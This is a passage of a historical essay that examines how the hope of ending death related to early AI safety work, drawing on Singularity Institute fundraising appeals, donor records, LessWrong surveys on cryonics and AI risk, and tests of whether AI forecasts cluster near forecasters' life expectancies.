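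Yudkowsky relied more on the size of the risk. After 2002 he thought that only a small fraction of possible AI designs would be safe, and at that level of risk even the person-affecting model favours caution. With a 99% risk, the optimal wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is 35.5 years if safety work removes a hundredth of the risk each year. If it removes none, the best choice is never to launch superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they still dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures" and would think it a great tragedy if nobody ever built minds smarter than ours. A person can therefore hate death as much as Yudkowsky does and still want AI development to stop, mainly because they think the risk is so high.

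When Bostrom focused on people now alive in his 2026 paper, some readers wondered why he had changed his emphasis. He explained that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but the paper was getting too long, so he left that part for future work "which might never get done".

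## Money, events and recruits

The Singularity Institute depended on donations, so it had to keep explaining what the money was for. Its mission statements and appeals reflected guesses about what would persuade donors. They are therefore good evidence of whether the institute expected the prospect of ending death to attract donations, but much weaker evidence of why people gave.

### What the institute asked for

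On 11 March 1999, according to the announcement *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky opened a mailing list for people who wanted to reach the singularity "as fast as possible". This was more than a year before the institute existed. Members were to pool resources and advice on particular projects and keep general debate about the future off the list. They had to share the goal but did not have to say why they wanted it, so membership does not show how many of them hoped to avoid death.

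In 2001, Yudkowsky restated the institute's founding mission more boldly in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a Foresight Institute notice inviting the first tax-deductible donations. He wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the program that would become the first AI to surpass the human level. He promised no particular benefit, and Foresight's readers probably didn't need one explained.

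The institute made a fuller case in 2002 on two web pages. In *Effective Altruism*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023), a critic of the movement, quotes archived copies of both. On one page, about small donations, the institute called the singularity "the most effective means we know for investing a given amount of money" to do the most good for the most people. On the other, it said smarter-than-human AI would be a way of directly solving "cancer, AIDS, world hunger, poverty, et cetera".

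The reasoning is that a dollar that brings superintelligence nearer does more good than a dollar spent on cancer research, because a superintelligence could solve many other problems as well as cancer. This holds only if the dollar makes a real difference to when the AI arrives and the AI acts in our interests.

Aubrey de Grey, an English researcher who campaigns for a cure for ageing, made a similar appeal in 2006, which Gleiberman also quotes. He pointed out that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that almost never kill the young, and concluded that curing ageing would save more lives than anything else. He was counting the death of a ninety-year-old as a life to be saved. Donors had to agree with much less to accept the institute's list of cancer, AIDS, hunger and poverty, and someone who thought it perfectly all right to die at eighty-five could have given money for those reasons.

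By contrast, Yudkowsky's quick summary of Friendly behaviour for the Extropians a year earlier had included eliminating involuntary death. He may have thought strangers would be more willing to pay to cure cancer than to end involuntary death.

In November 2002 the institute nearly lost its only researcher, Yudkowsky, when Brian and Sabine Atkins ran into financial trouble and had to stop supporting him. They had been paying him $24,000 a year and lending him somewhere to live. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked the Extropians list for help. Another donor had covered four months, and he thought he needed about $32,000 a year after that. He expected little from the big foundations because he thought their committees were afraid of looking foolish, and he hoped for a rich individual who could decide quickly. He listed "building a Singularity movement"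 among the work already under way. He didn't mention ageing or the daily death toll, though he was writing to the audience most likely to care about them.

### Safety enters the appeals

By 2004 the institute was describing itself as both dedicated to creating the Singularity and cautious about existential risk. That April, Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied a self-description in which the institute was "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". A month later its new executive director, Tyler Emerson, sent out its first bulletin. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, set out a policy of not starting any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. The same bulletin says that to accelerate the singularity "one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and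 discusses plans to hire programmers.

The policy matches the change of mind that Yudkowsky dated to late 2002. The institute had told donors that it would build the AI, and now it had to tell them that it wouldn't start until the theory was ready. This suggests that it wanted to do more than sound responsible, since it could have done that by promising to be careful and going ahead.

Emerson still cited medical benefits, writing that safely enhanced intelligence would make it much easier to prevent and treat Alzheimer's and AIDS. Emerson also wrote that the institute offered a rare chance for "rational philanthropy". The only references to ageing are the mention of Alzheimer's and the name of de Grey, who was due to speak at a conference the institute was sponsoring. The appeal had not yet raised much money. The gifts listed in the bulletin for March and April total about $9,000, including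 $7,000 from Edwin Evans.

Six years later, in 2010, Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, offered to match donations to the institute up to $125,000. The institute's announcement, the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, defined "optimal philanthropy" as maximising the expected future benefit to humanity per charitable dollar. This was nearly the same claim as in 2002, but the institute now based it on making the arrival of superhuman AI safer, rather than on bringing the singularity closer.

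The fundraising appeal *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) also presented reducing existential risk as the best use of a donor's money. That winter Louie (2011), in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, wrote that academic books on robot ethics had missed the most important concern, "how to ensure that smarter-than-human AI benefits humanity". A Gizmodo article asked readers for a single dollar to help stop hostile machines.

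Safety had become a condition of the institute's work by 2004 and the main reason for giving to it by 2010. Its 2002 appeals to donors had already cited cancer and hunger instead of the death toll cited in Yudkowsky's early essay. The institute moved towards safety years before effective altruists (people who try to find the most good they can do with their money or careers) gave it much support, so it can't simply have been catering to them.

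### Thiel's two causes

Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, is the best-documented link between money for life extension and money for AI safety. In September 2006 he promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which supported de Grey's work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). VentureBeat quotes the gift's purpose as research into the "alleviation and eventual reversal of the debilities caused by aging".

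Thiel also gave to the Singularity Institute in 2006 and gave it $125,000 in 2007, according to *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong user's study of the institute's tax returns. His $3.5 million for work on ageing was 28 times the 2007 gift, which suggests that he cared more about ageing than about AI.

The comparison is misleading because most of the larger sum was conditional. Digital Journal's *PayPal Co-Founder Funds Controversial Group Hoping to Make Humans Immortal* reports that Thiel would give $500,000 over three years to a pilot project. The other $3 million depended on what the foundation could raise elsewhere, so Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, September 25 2006* presented it to readers as "a $6 Million Challenge". The firm part of the pledge was about $167,000 a year, close to what he gave the institute in 2007, so on those figures he was funding the foundation and the institute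 on roughly the same scale.

Thiel gave different reasons for the two gifts. The institute's summer 2011 appeal quotes him on the need for AI to be friendly, while the Methuselah pledge was about the illnesses of old age. It's quite possible that he saw a friendly superintelligence as the surest route to a longer life, but that reason doesn't appear in the wording of either gift.

Thiel wasn't the only large donor. The tax returns for 2007 also record $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell, which with Thiel's money makes $323,000. *SIAI* found that a handful of people paid for most of the institute, rather than the many small futurist donors it had expected. Generalising about donors is therefore risky, because a single rich man who also wanted to end ageing could supply more than a third of the money from large gifts in a year, whatever the other supporters thought.

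The author is another example of the overlap. They already belonged to Alcor, the cryonics organisation, and gave it money. They became more interested in the institute after reading about its training programmes on LessWrong, and decided to donate after reviewing its accounts, subject to what their wife would accept. They attribute the decision to concern about existential risk and don't connect it with Alcor, except in a joke that spending the household's money without asking raises their "personal existential risk".

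### Shared platforms

Records of meetings and conferences show that the institute regularly spoke to people who hoped to live much longer. Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins met through the Extropians' mailing list, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of an early Wikipedia article. In August 2004 the institute helped sponsor TransVision, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, where the speakers included Bostrom, de Grey and Natasha Vita-More, the president of Extropy Institute. In 2005 its representatives gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford, at the Terasem Foundation and at a life-extension conference run by the Immortality Institute.

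It is harder to show that life-extension groups supplied the staff. Emerson's bulletin describes his background as running and funding nonprofits. It describes Michael Anissimov, the new advocacy director, as a volunteer of two years who was well known in the "singularity community". It mentions no earlier work on ageing or cryonics by either man, though they might well have done some, since a bulletin isn't a full biography.

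A shared name is also weak evidence of a connection. Yudkowsky once told the Foresight Institute that a David Gobel and a partner had started a computing company after discussions on the Extropians and Singularitarians lists. A David Gobel also co-founded the Methuselah Foundation, the charity that Thiel later supported. If they were the same man, he took part in Yudkowsky's Singularitarians list before helping to set up the charity. This is a plausible guess, since the notice contains no other details about who he was.

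### The Singularity Summits

From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which it had started with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The first was at Stanford. Kurzweil was trying to stay alive and healthy until superhuman AI arrived, because he expected it to finish defeating ageing.

Entry to the Summits was free at first, and the 2007 meeting cost the institute $101,577. In 2008 the institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsors, and by 2010 the conference was making a profit. *SIAI* treats it as the institute's best outreach, since donors and researchers met there and newspapers wrote about it.

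The institute's own speakers talked mainly about AI and risk. In 2009 Anna Salamon spoke about how to shape an intelligence explosion (a rapid series of improvements in which each AI designs a better one), Yudkowsky about the mental biases that make people misjudge giant risks, and Ben Goertzel about routes to beneficial AI. Other speakers advocated longer life, including Laura Deming at the 2012 Summit, an eighteen-year-old with a Thiel fellowship and an interest in anti-ageing research. When someone asked her whether the rich would gain most from life-extending technology, she answered, "Malevolent rich people are not inherent in the system".

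This exchange comes from Mic's *Human Immortality*, which made living for ever the theme of its whole report on the conference. Its reporter also wondered whether people project their deepest hopes onto the unknowable. Yudkowsky had said much the same about himself in 1998, when he noticed how easily his wishes shaped his picture of the singularity.

People who wanted to defeat ageing were not always optimistic about AI. De Grey told one audience, in IEET's *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*, that the "real big deal" about the singularity was "the negative side rather than the positive side", even though he was a biologist working to end ageing as soon as possible and had every reason to welcome a machine that could do it for him.

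The tax returns give estimated attendance, but these estimates don't show why people bought tickets or what they left caring about. Someone could have come to hear about longer life and left worried about AI, or come to hear about AI and left interested in longer life.

### Essays first, or a novel

Most of the institute's later supporters probably discovered its ideas online. Yudkowsky wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias* from 2006, mostly about how people reason and why they get things wrong. In late 2008, he and Robin Hanson argued there at length about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013, with chapters such as "Friendliness Factors" and "The First World Takeover".

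In December 2008, both men paused their argument about AI to write posts urging readers to sign up for cryonics, which they presented as a point of agreement. A regular reader of the blog would therefore have met the case against death and the case for worrying about AI within the same few weeks, from the same two people.

When LessWrong opened in early 2009, its founders asked people not to discuss the singularity or artificial general intelligence until the end of April, so that these subjects wouldn't take over. The first visitors found essays about biases and probability, and they could read for some time without learning that the Singularity Institute hoped to recruit them. The *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) later stated openly that the institute maintained the site and that its salaried staff had written much of the core content.

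Many others came in through a piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published online in instalments between February 2010 and March 2015 under the pen name Less Wrong. In his version, Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, and Harry has grown up on science and science fiction. Harry tells the headmaster, Dumbledore, that he wants to live one more day and that tomorrow he will still want the same, so by mathematical induction he wants to live for ever. Dumbledore answers that death is part of the natural order and that a wise person learns to accept it, but Harry thinks this is an excuse.

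The disagreement matters to the plot. Dementors guard the wizards' prison and feed on happiness, and ordinary wizards can drive them away by concentrating on a happy memory. Harry works out that Dementors are a form of death and that the memory helps only by distracting the wizard from this. He destroys a Dementor by thinking instead of a future in which humanity has defeated death.

AI has almost no part in the story. Something like the problem of controlling it appears near the end, when Voldemort, frightened by a prophecy that Harry will destroy the world, forces him to take a magical vow not to. Readers who knew Yudkowsky's other work could see this as a powerful and not very wise mind accepting a constraint before it did any damage, but a teenager reading for the fantasy would more likely have seen a clever twist.

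Readers of the novel therefore encountered death as the enemy first, and learned about AI only if they went beyond the book. Yudkowsky's chapter notes encouraged this by pointing them to LessWrong, rationality workshops and his institute's work. Of all the institute's ways of reaching people, the novel best supports the idea that the anti-death commitment brought recruits to AI safety.

But people can enjoy a story without adopting its hero's opinions, and much of the fun of this novel is watching a boy apply the scientific method to spells. Readers who moved on to LessWrong found hundreds of essays on reasoning before they reached much about AI. Some presumably stayed for the essays, while Harry presumably persuaded others about death and Yudkowsky persuaded them about AI a year later. We can't say the novel drew recruits because of its opposition to death without knowing how many readers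 would have followed the same links from an equally clever book in which Harry accepted that he would die.

### The charity evaluators

By June 2010, several people had asked GiveWell for its view of the Singularity Institute. GiveWell assesses charities by how much good they do for the money, and had made its name by recommending programmes in poor countries. It responded with a post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). Its writer knew the subject only from *Overcoming Bias*, LessWrong and a conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar, and liked the community because so many of its members thought hard about how to do as much good as possible. GiveWell did not yet see a strong case for donating to the institute.

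The interest was in doing good efficiently, and the institute had used that language since 2002. In a recorded conversation in February 2011, GiveWell said it agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views (GiveWell 2011). It accepted that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly one would be "astronomically beneficial". Its doubts were about the organisation, and it wanted to know whether to advise existing donors to keep giving or stop.

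The institute answered later criticism from Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, on the same terms. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, its executive director introduces himself as someone who thinks that reducing existential risk is really important and that the institute is an important target for optimal philanthropy. The two sides disagreed about whether a small and rather disorganised group could affect the outcome, which they could argue about without taking a view on ageing.

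Karnofsky and Yudkowsky did come close to the subject in a January 2014 conversation, published by Open Philanthropy (2014), about how to count people who will exist only if humanity survives. Yudkowsky said he did not think causing a life to exist was as valuable as saving one, but that the difference was less than tenfold. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether to multiply such numbers at all. Yudkowsky's answer gives extra weight to people who are already alive, as one might expect given his hatred of death. The extra weight makes little difference to his conclusion, because future people could so heavily outnumber us.

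### New names and new money

The institute's public appearance changed considerably between late 2012 and early 2013. It announced that Singularity University, a separate organisation founded by Kurzweil and others, had acquired the Summit, where the institute had shared a stage with campaigners for longer life. It had already spun off its rationality training, and it removed the word "singularity" from its name when it became MIRI. A newcomer in 2013 would have seen less about immortality than one in 2012, even if the staff's beliefs had not changed.

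*Superintelligence* brought Bostrom's arguments to a much larger public in 2014, including the businessman Elon Musk, who recommended the book. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new body that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico where academic and industrial AI researchers met people from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. The letter suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty, a list close to the one the Singularity Institute had given its donors in 2002, and didn't mention ageing. Musk gave $10 million for the research the letter called for.

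MIRI's own fundraiser that summer appealed to effective altruists. Soares (2015), then its executive director, described its work as removing the technical obstacles to designing beneficial AI smarter than humans. The fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, or about $2,400 each on average. The total was nearly twice what Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell together had given in 2007.

Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, then overtook all the earlier funders. It had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The same article describes MIRI's mission as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems", to make them safer and more reliable. A person could work on that mission without having a view on life extension.

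### Different people, or a different face?

*Timeline of AI safety* treats 2000 to 2012 as one period, when AI safety was closely connected to transhumanism and relied on Thiel and Tallinn for much of its money. Ending death comes up much less after that, either because the people who cared about it became a minority or because they stopped talking about it.

There is good evidence that some of them chose to present themselves differently. Yudkowsky explained on his website that the word "Singularity" had picked up "unsavory connotations" since the Singularity Institute's founding, and told readers to forget the word and look at the issue. James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association advised transhumanists in a 2002 strategy paper, described by Gleiberman, to win public support by stressing safety and fairness. His paper shows that people in related circles had thought about how a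 concern for safety would look to the public, though he was writing about transhuman technologies in general and didn't speak for the institute.

The old hopes also survived in less prominent places. By 2018 MIRI's website was mainly about technical research, but in a footnote to that year's research update, Soares wrote that never building superhuman AI would be "a tragedy comparable (on an astronomical scale) to AGI wiping us out". Gleiberman uses such passages to argue that the concern with safety disguises a transhumanist programme. They show that the staff still wanted the technology, but not that the concern was a pretence. If it had been, the institute's refusal to start building before it had a proof would be hard to explain.

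The change of membership is just as well documented, at least for funding. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview for people deciding what to fund, starts from the possibility that machines will do most or all human intellectual work this century. It then discusses what might go wrong, and ageing is not part of the argument. Nobody had asked the machine-learning researchers who came to Puerto Rico about cryonics during their careers, and neither they nor the funders had an anti-death message to hide.

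Both explanations are therefore partly right, but they apply to different people. Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues kept the belief but spoke of it less when they asked for money. Most of the newcomers seem to have joined for reasons that didn't involve it. Finding out how many of them privately shared it would take surveys, because grant records don't include donors' views on death.

Grants can even be misleading evidence. Gleiberman's references include at least three grants that Open Philanthropy made between 2017 and 2023 to Irina Conboy's research on ageing at Berkeley, the last worth about $3 million. As with Thiel's giving ten years earlier, one donor was paying for both AI safety and the biology of ageing. Yet Open Philanthropy also funded many other things, and a funder that likes neglected science with a small chance of a large result could arrive at both causes independently.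 The same may be true of Thiel, and of the Alcor member who went through the institute's tax returns.

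## Surveys and forecast records

Volunteers have surveyed the readers of LessWrong on and off since 2009. Readers said whether they had signed up for cryonics, and how likely they thought it was that cryonics would work and that someone alive at the time would reach the age of 1,000. The surveys are the only direct measure of such beliefs among people close to the early AI safety groups.

Few of these readers worked on AI. In 2014, 42 of the 1,503 respondents gave it as their field. The regular questions also didn't cover the anti-death commitment. The closest measure is whether respondents had signed up for cryonics, which takes money and paperwork. Someone who hates death but thinks a frozen brain is beyond repair would also have no reason to sign up.

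### Signing up for cryonics

Scott Alexander, the blogger who ran the early surveys, was surprised by how few respondents had signed up for cryonics in 2009. He counted three in *Survey Results*, despite what he called "seemingly overwhelming support for cryonics any time someone mentions it". The number rose to 47 in *2011 Survey Results* and 64 in *2014 Survey Results*. The table gives the figures for seven of the surveys, along with the average probability respondents gave that someone now alive would live to the age of 1,000.

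| Survey | Respondents | Signed up | Share | Reaching 1,000: mean | Reaching 1,000: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 3 | 1.8% | 29% | 20% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 47 | 4.3% | 24% | 10% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 44 | 3.7% | 25% | 10% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 64 | 4.3% | 25% | 10% |
| 2016 | 2,565 | 47 | 1.8% | not available | not available |
| 2022 | 186 | 5 | 2.7% | 36% | 25% |
| 2023 | 558 | 24 | 4.3% | 33% | 20% |

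The low share in 2016 comes from the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* and probably understates the true figure, because many people skipped questions that year. Only 1,766 people answered another question that the Foundation reports. If about as many answered the cryonics question, the share was closer to 2.7%. The 2022 figure is based on five people.

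Even the lowest of these shares is far above the rate in the general population. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who pooled the early surveys in *LessWrong and cryonics*, puts Alcor's worldwide membership at 1,062. The 64 signed-up respondents in the 2014 survey would make up 6% of that, although some may have signed up with another organisation. The Brain Preservation Foundation estimated that about 2,500 people had signed up worldwide and calculated that LessWrong's rate was some 50,000 times the expected one. That comparison is with all of humanity, including billions who have never heard of cryonics or couldn't afford it. A comparison with young American programmers would give a smaller multiple, though surely still a large one.

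Many more respondents wanted cryonics than signed up for it. In 2014, 398 said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it or couldn't do so where they lived, about six for every one who had signed up. The ratio was almost the same in 2023, at 153 to 24. Among those who answered the question, the share who didn't want cryonics was 25% in 2014 and 29% in 2023. Over the same years, AI came to dominate the site so much that the 2023 organisers asked whether this had been good for the world. Interest in cryonics barely changed while interest in AI grew enormously, which is weak evidence against the view that one drives the other.

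Cryonics was never a consensus view either. In 2016, 252 people, or 14% of those who answered, named this part of the site's philosophy as one of their major frustrations with the site.

### Veterans and newcomers

In the 2013 survey, which 1,636 people took, experienced members were more likely than newcomers to have signed up for cryonics but thought it less likely to work. Alexander found that 13% of experienced members had signed up, compared with none of the newcomers. Only 25% of experienced members rejected the idea outright, compared with 48% of newcomers. Experienced members gave an average person frozen today a 15% chance of revival, and newcomers gave 21%, although a gap of that size could fairly easily be chance.

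*Rationalists are less credulous but better at taking ideas seriously* argues that time on LessWrong teaches people to accept a low chance of success when the possible benefit is large enough. Someone who gives cryonics a 15% chance of working and expects centuries of good life if it does may think the fees are a bargain.

That reasoning holds only if the centuries are worth having, so another possible explanation is that the veterans simply hated death more. When readers questioned him, Alexander acknowledged that this would fit the figures equally well and suggested testing it in the next survey. No such question appears in the 2014 results.

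Separating experienced members who had signed up for cryonics from those who hadn't also partly explains the puzzle. Mitchell Porter, a reader who went back to the 2013 data, found that those who had signed up gave cryonics a 26% chance on average, while those who hadn't gave it 12%. The low average among experienced members therefore came mostly from those who hadn't signed up, and those who had were more hopeful than the typical newcomer.

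Branwen tried to settle the matter with all the surveys from 2009 to 2014, leaving out people who said they had answered before. This gave 3,920 responses, but 36% of them lacked an answer on the odds of revival, on cryonics status or on karma, the score members earn when others vote for their posts. About 2,500 were left. Among these, the correlations were weak:

- Belief that cryonics would work had a correlation of 0.27 with how far a person had gone towards signing up.
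- Karma had a correlation of 0.06 with how far they had gone.
- Karma had a correlation of −0.04 with belief that it would work.

A correlation of 1 means two things rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other, so a person's odds of revival account for about 7% of the differences in interest, and karma accounts for less than 0.5%.

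Karma is a poor measure of experience because more than half of those who reported it had a score of zero, while the highest was 15,000. After compressing the scale, Branwen saw that members with little karma gave answers ranging from near zero to near certainty, while those with a lot tended to answer about 12%. He took this as evidence against the idea that senior members signed up out of overconfidence. He also wrote code to compare whether experience affects signing up directly or only through belief, but didn't report a result.

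The 2023 survey found a similar pattern. According to *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics*, people who had signed up gave cryonics a median 17.5% chance of success. The median was 30% among those who wanted to sign up but had put it off, 10% among those still considering it, and 5% among those who weren't interested. One reader suggested that age might explain part of this, since young people have less money and less urgency, and can expect the methods to improve before they need them.

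Most people who had paid for cryonics thought they would probably stay dead, and they were not the group most convinced that it works. If the wish to live distorted people's beliefs, they should have been the most convinced, so this counts against one simple kind of wishful thinking. They seem to differ from other people mainly in how much they want a small chance of more life. An estimate of 17.5% could still be far too high, though, and nobody knows the true probability.

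### Which disaster they expected

The survey asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI did not rank first in 2011, 2012 or 2014, even though the respondents were readers of a site that Yudkowsky had started and that his institute used for recruiting. In 2011 it came second with 16.5% of respondents, behind a bioengineered pandemic with 17.8%. It fell to third in 2012, at 13.5%, behind environmental collapse. In 2014 it was second again, at 16.2%, behind bioengineered pandemics at 20.6% and just ahead of nuclear war at 15.8%.

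These answers probably understate the concern about AI. In 2014, a quarter of respondents who gave a date for the singularity chose 2150 or later, so they could have considered AI the greatest danger without expecting it to kill anyone this century. The question also groups a plague that kills 90% of people with an AI that kills everyone, although Bostrom's definition of existential risk distinguishes them because the plague's survivors might recover.

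Still, about five readers in six didn't choose AI as the most likely disaster. In the same survey, the median reader gave a 10% chance that anyone now living would reach 1,000, and the average was 25% because a minority thought it quite likely. In 2011, men put the chance at 24.7% on average and women at 9.2%.

Donations were less evenly divided. Respondents to the 2012 survey had given an average of $309 in the past year to the Singularity Institute and its rationality offshoot, and $13 to charities working on ageing. Most respondents gave nothing to either, so a few large gifts account for nearly all the difference. Still, if the donors mainly wanted longer lives, they passed over the research aimed directly at that goal. They may have believed that AI would extend lives sooner than ageing research would, or they may have given because they were worried about AI.

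### Does one belief go with the other?

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of whether people who had signed up for cryonics worried more about AI than people who hadn't, although the public data files contain answers about both cryonics and AI.

The closest thing to a test is in *2014 Survey Results*. Respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5, and Alexander published its correlations with other beliefs:

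| Belief | Correlation with support for MIRI's mission |
|---|---|
| Someone now alive will reach 1,000 | 0.29 |
| The many-worlds theory is true | 0.26 |
| Cryonics will work | 0.22 |
| We live in a computer simulation | 0.19 |
| God exists | −0.10 |

People who expected much longer lives were somewhat more likely to support MIRI. Belief in many worlds, a theory in physics that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, has almost the same correlation with support. Many worlds has nothing to do with ageing or AI, but Yudkowsky argued for it on the same blog where he wrote about them. This weakens what would otherwise look like modest evidence for the influence of the anti-death commitment.

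Alexander suggested that the answers reflected a general tendency to agree with the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected essays. A reader who found Yudkowsky persuasive on physics would probably find him persuasive on cryonics and AI too. If Alexander was right, belief in longer life and support for MIRI go together because people learned both from Yudkowsky.

In the same survey, readers who thought someone would live to 1,000 were slightly more inclined to expect a global catastrophe this century, with a correlation of 0.13, so optimism about lifespans evidently didn't make people complacent. Alexander was puzzled that people who held the site's typical views seemed less worried about a catastrophe. The correlation means the reverse, because respondents had estimated the chance of reaching 2100 *without* one.

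A reader's analysis posted under *2011 Survey Results* combined karma, time in the community and the share of the Sequences read into one measure of how strongly each of 822 people was tied to LessWrong. People with strong ties more often named AI as the most likely catastrophe, and were also more likely to have signed up for cryonics or to be considering it. Even a direct comparison of cryonics status with fear of AI could therefore mislead, because it would show a link even if both came only from spending years on the site.

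The numbers are also small. If the 64 people who had signed up in 2014 were no more worried about AI than everyone else, about ten of them would have named it as the most likely catastrophe, though chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. Only a count of about sixteen or more would suggest a real difference, so a moderate one could go unnoticed.

### Dates just inside a lifetime

Forecasts allow a different test, because a person who badly wants to live to see the singularity has a motive to predict it soon. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, popularised this suspicion in a 2007 blog post, *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected public predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers. She compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy and found that they matched closely. The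 journalist Joel Garreau had noticed something similar. Kelly proposed as a rule that people predict the technologies they hope for will arrive at about the latest date that still falls within their expected lifetimes.

Individual cases can't settle whether forecasters tend to predict superhuman intelligence near the end of their own lives, because examples and exceptions are both easy to find. Vinge, born in 1944, gave 2030 as his outer limit, when he would have been about eighty-five. The young Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010, when he would be thirty.

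Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested the rule in 2012, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The charge of bias might embarrass their employers, but others could check the database they used. Researchers for the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these 95 to a single date and compared it with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the rule held, the predicted dates should have clustered around the time each forecaster could expect to die.

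"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found no tendency for forecasters to place the arrival of human-level AI near the end of their own lives. Over a third of the forecasters put it between 15 and 25 years away, which is near enough to make the work seem important but too far off for the forecast to be proved wrong soon.

This habit could explain what Maes saw. Let *a* be a forecaster's age, *L* the age to which he or she expects to live, and *T* the predicted number of years until AI. Kelly's rule says roughly that

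*T* = *L* − *a*

so each extra year of age should take a year off the wait. Under the other habit, *T* is about 20 whatever the forecaster's age. With *L* at seventy, a fifty-year-old gives the same answer under both, and a small collection of predictions by middle-aged professors would look like evidence for Kelly's rule. Only younger and older forecasters can separate the two. A thirty-year-old should say forty years under the rule and twenty under the habit.

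AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later examined the same database and found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be. This fits the habit of predicting AI a similar number of years ahead, but counts against the rule that forecasters predict it near the end of their own lives. The project's founder, Katja Grace, also found a serious mistake in the 2012 paper. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, but they agreed that this finding rested on a misreading of the spreadsheet. The mistake did not affect the comparison with life expectancy.

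### The dates that LessWrong readers gave

The LessWrong surveys provide another check, since respondents gave both their age and a date for the singularity. The last column of this table shows how old a person of the median age would have been at the median singularity date. The table includes later results from *2022 Survey Results* and from 2023.

| Survey | Median age | Median date for the singularity | Age at that date |
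|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 25 | 2067 | 83 |
| 2011 | 25 | 2080 | 94 |
| 2014 | 26 | 2090 | 102 |
| 2022 | 28 | 2043 | 49 |
| 2023 | 29 | 2040 | 46 |

The 2009 result roughly matches Kelly's rule. In 2014 the median reader expected the singularity more than twenty years after the end of an ordinary lifespan, and in 2022 well before it. The date moved 47 years closer between those two surveys while the median age rose by two years, so readers can't have been basing it on their own life expectancy. Progress in AI is a much more plausible reason for the change.

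Medians can hide a pattern among individuals, but Alexander's list of correlations for 2014 doesn't include one between age and the predicted date of the singularity. The list goes down to correlations of about 0.1, so this one was presumably weaker. The check is rough because a few people gave dates centuries away, and such answers can mask a correlation.

In 2014, older respondents were slightly less likely to believe that cryonics would work, that anyone alive would reach 1,000, or that MIRI's mission was good. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* found that respondents over 26 gave cryonics a median 7% chance of working, compared with 10% for all respondents. If fear of one's own death produced these beliefs, they should grow stronger with age. But "older" here mostly means people in their thirties, and sixty-year-olds who read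 LessWrong are probably not typical of their age group.

Newer forecasts reveal little about whether people fitted their dates to their lifespans. By 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI within a few years, and nearly everybody who might give a date like 2029, whether they are thirty or seventy, can expect to live that long. Only the older predictions, which are spread over many decades, can still show whether people did so. If the forecasts of 2026 are about right, the readers of 2014 expected the singularity decades too late, whereas hope would have led them to expect it too early.

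### Who answers, and which came first

The surveys and the database contain only people who chose to take part. In 2012 Alexander knew of people who had built much of their lives around the community but had never filled in the survey. People who feel strongly about cryonics may also be more likely to answer a question about it. The experienced members of 2013 were those who had stayed, and readers put off by talk of cryonics had had years to leave. The 13% could therefore be high because LessWrong persuaded people to sign up for cryonics, because those who had signed up stayed longest, or because the earliest readers came from transhumanist circles and the later ones often came from Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* novel.

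Published forecasts have a similar problem. Someone who thinks human-level AI is two hundred years away has little reason to write about it, and few editors would want the article, so most published dates will fall within a few decades even if every forecaster is honest. This selection could create the pattern Kelly described without any wishful thinking. Armstrong and Sotala still didn't find that pattern, which makes their result somewhat stronger.

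Their database doesn't record which forecasters hoped to live for centuries, and reanalysis can't supply that information. A sharper test would be whether people who had signed up for cryonics gave earlier dates than people of the same age who had rejected it. The LessWrong survey files would allow this comparison. In 2014, 64 respondents had signed up and 361 didn't want to, and in a group of that size a correlation of roughly 0.1 would be distinguishable from chance.

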